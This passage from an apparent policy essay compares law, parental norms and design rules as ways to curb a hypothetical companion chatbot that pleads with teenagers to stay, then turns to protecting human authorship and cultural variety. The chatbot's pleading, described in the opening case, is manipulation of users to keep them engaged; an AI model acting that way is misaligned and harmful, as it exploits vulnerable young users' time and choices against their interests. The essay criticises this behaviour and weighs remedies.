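The three approaches are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a companion chatbot has a million teenage users, who average two hours a day on it and similar apps. When they try to leave, it pleads with them to stay. Trials of companion chatbots have mostly found small average effects, but many parents are worried, and some teenagers say they would use it less if their friends did.

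| Approach | What it would change | Who could defect | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Companies must stop the pleading and close the app to minors at night | Foreign apps, general assistants outside the legal definition, teenagers who lie about their age | Designs that inspectors can test, and parents who don't help their children get round the rules |
| Social norm | Parents in one school year agree to keep their children off companion apps until 16 | Any family, or a teenager with a secret account | Honest age ratings and parental controls that work |
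| Design rule | The developer trains the chatbot to accept a goodbye and encourage plans with friends | A rival company, or the same company when growth slows | A law that binds rivals, and customers who value the change |

The law would reach teenagers whose parents pay no attention, but some of their time would move to apps it doesn't cover. If the law covers apps that account for 80% of the two million hours teenagers spend each day, and halves the time spent on them, it removes 800,000 hours. If a quarter of that time moves to apps outside the law, total use still falls by 600,000 hours, or 30%. Evasion weakens the law without making it useless, much as French stations played more French music even though they moved some of it to hours when few people listen. The result would be worse if the apps outside the law were also the most manipulative.

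Norms work well when teenagers use a chatbot because their friends do. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to delay smartphones until the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. A family's pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so that no child is the only one without a smartphone. The same method could work for chatbots, but parents can spot a phone much more easily than an app. A teenager with no friends at school, who may want the chatbot most, also has less to gain from the agreement.

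The design rule would change every conversation, including those that no parent or inspector is watching. It could also let the chatbot respond to the person, ending an idle chat but staying with someone in distress. However, the users who most like a chatbot begging them to stay might move to a rival. Companies can also adapt freely downloadable models, so a careful developer can't control what others build. Even a well-meaning company may reverse the change in an update after a quarter of poor financial results.

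In a workable combination, the law would ban pleading by chatbots and night-time use by minors, and require companies to let independent testers try new versions. Testers could catch a change within weeks, which would reduce the gain from cheating, as in the example of the two companies. Regulators could concentrate on app stores and payment firms, which are far fewer than the apps. Parents and schools would deal with the rest, including whether even an hour with a well-behaved chatbot is too much.

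Much of this would be hard to justify for adults. A ban on deceptive pleading would still make sense, but a night-time closure would take away a choice many adults would want to keep.

### Which protection suits which aim

Law and design protect individual choice best when they are combined. A legislature can ban deception and set a minimum standard for every seller, while designers can give people settings that suit them. Competition helps when users can see how products differ and switch easily. It helps least when the same feature keeps people using a product and harms them, as with the pleading chatbot.

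Norms and contracts seem to protect human authorship better than quotas or labels do, provided someone can check compliance. In tournament chess, the audience shares the norm against computer help, and officials can search players. Hollywood's unions deal with a few large employers and can see who turned up to work. Novelists have neither advantage, so seals certifying human authorship will probably do more for authors whom readers already trust than for the trade as a whole.

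Variety between cultures needs public action most, because a single buyer or company gains little by preserving it. The precedents suggest that paying for work and helping people find it is better than simply requiring a certain amount. French public stations exceeded the quota, while Korean producers met a numerical target with films that few people wanted to see. In Latvia, three measures would support one another: money for Latvian songwriters, a Latvian language model that local institutions help to run, and a rule that makes streaming services show Latvian songs to people in the country. Latvia might struggle to defend the streaming rule in a trade dispute, but as an EU member it would not have to negotiate alone.
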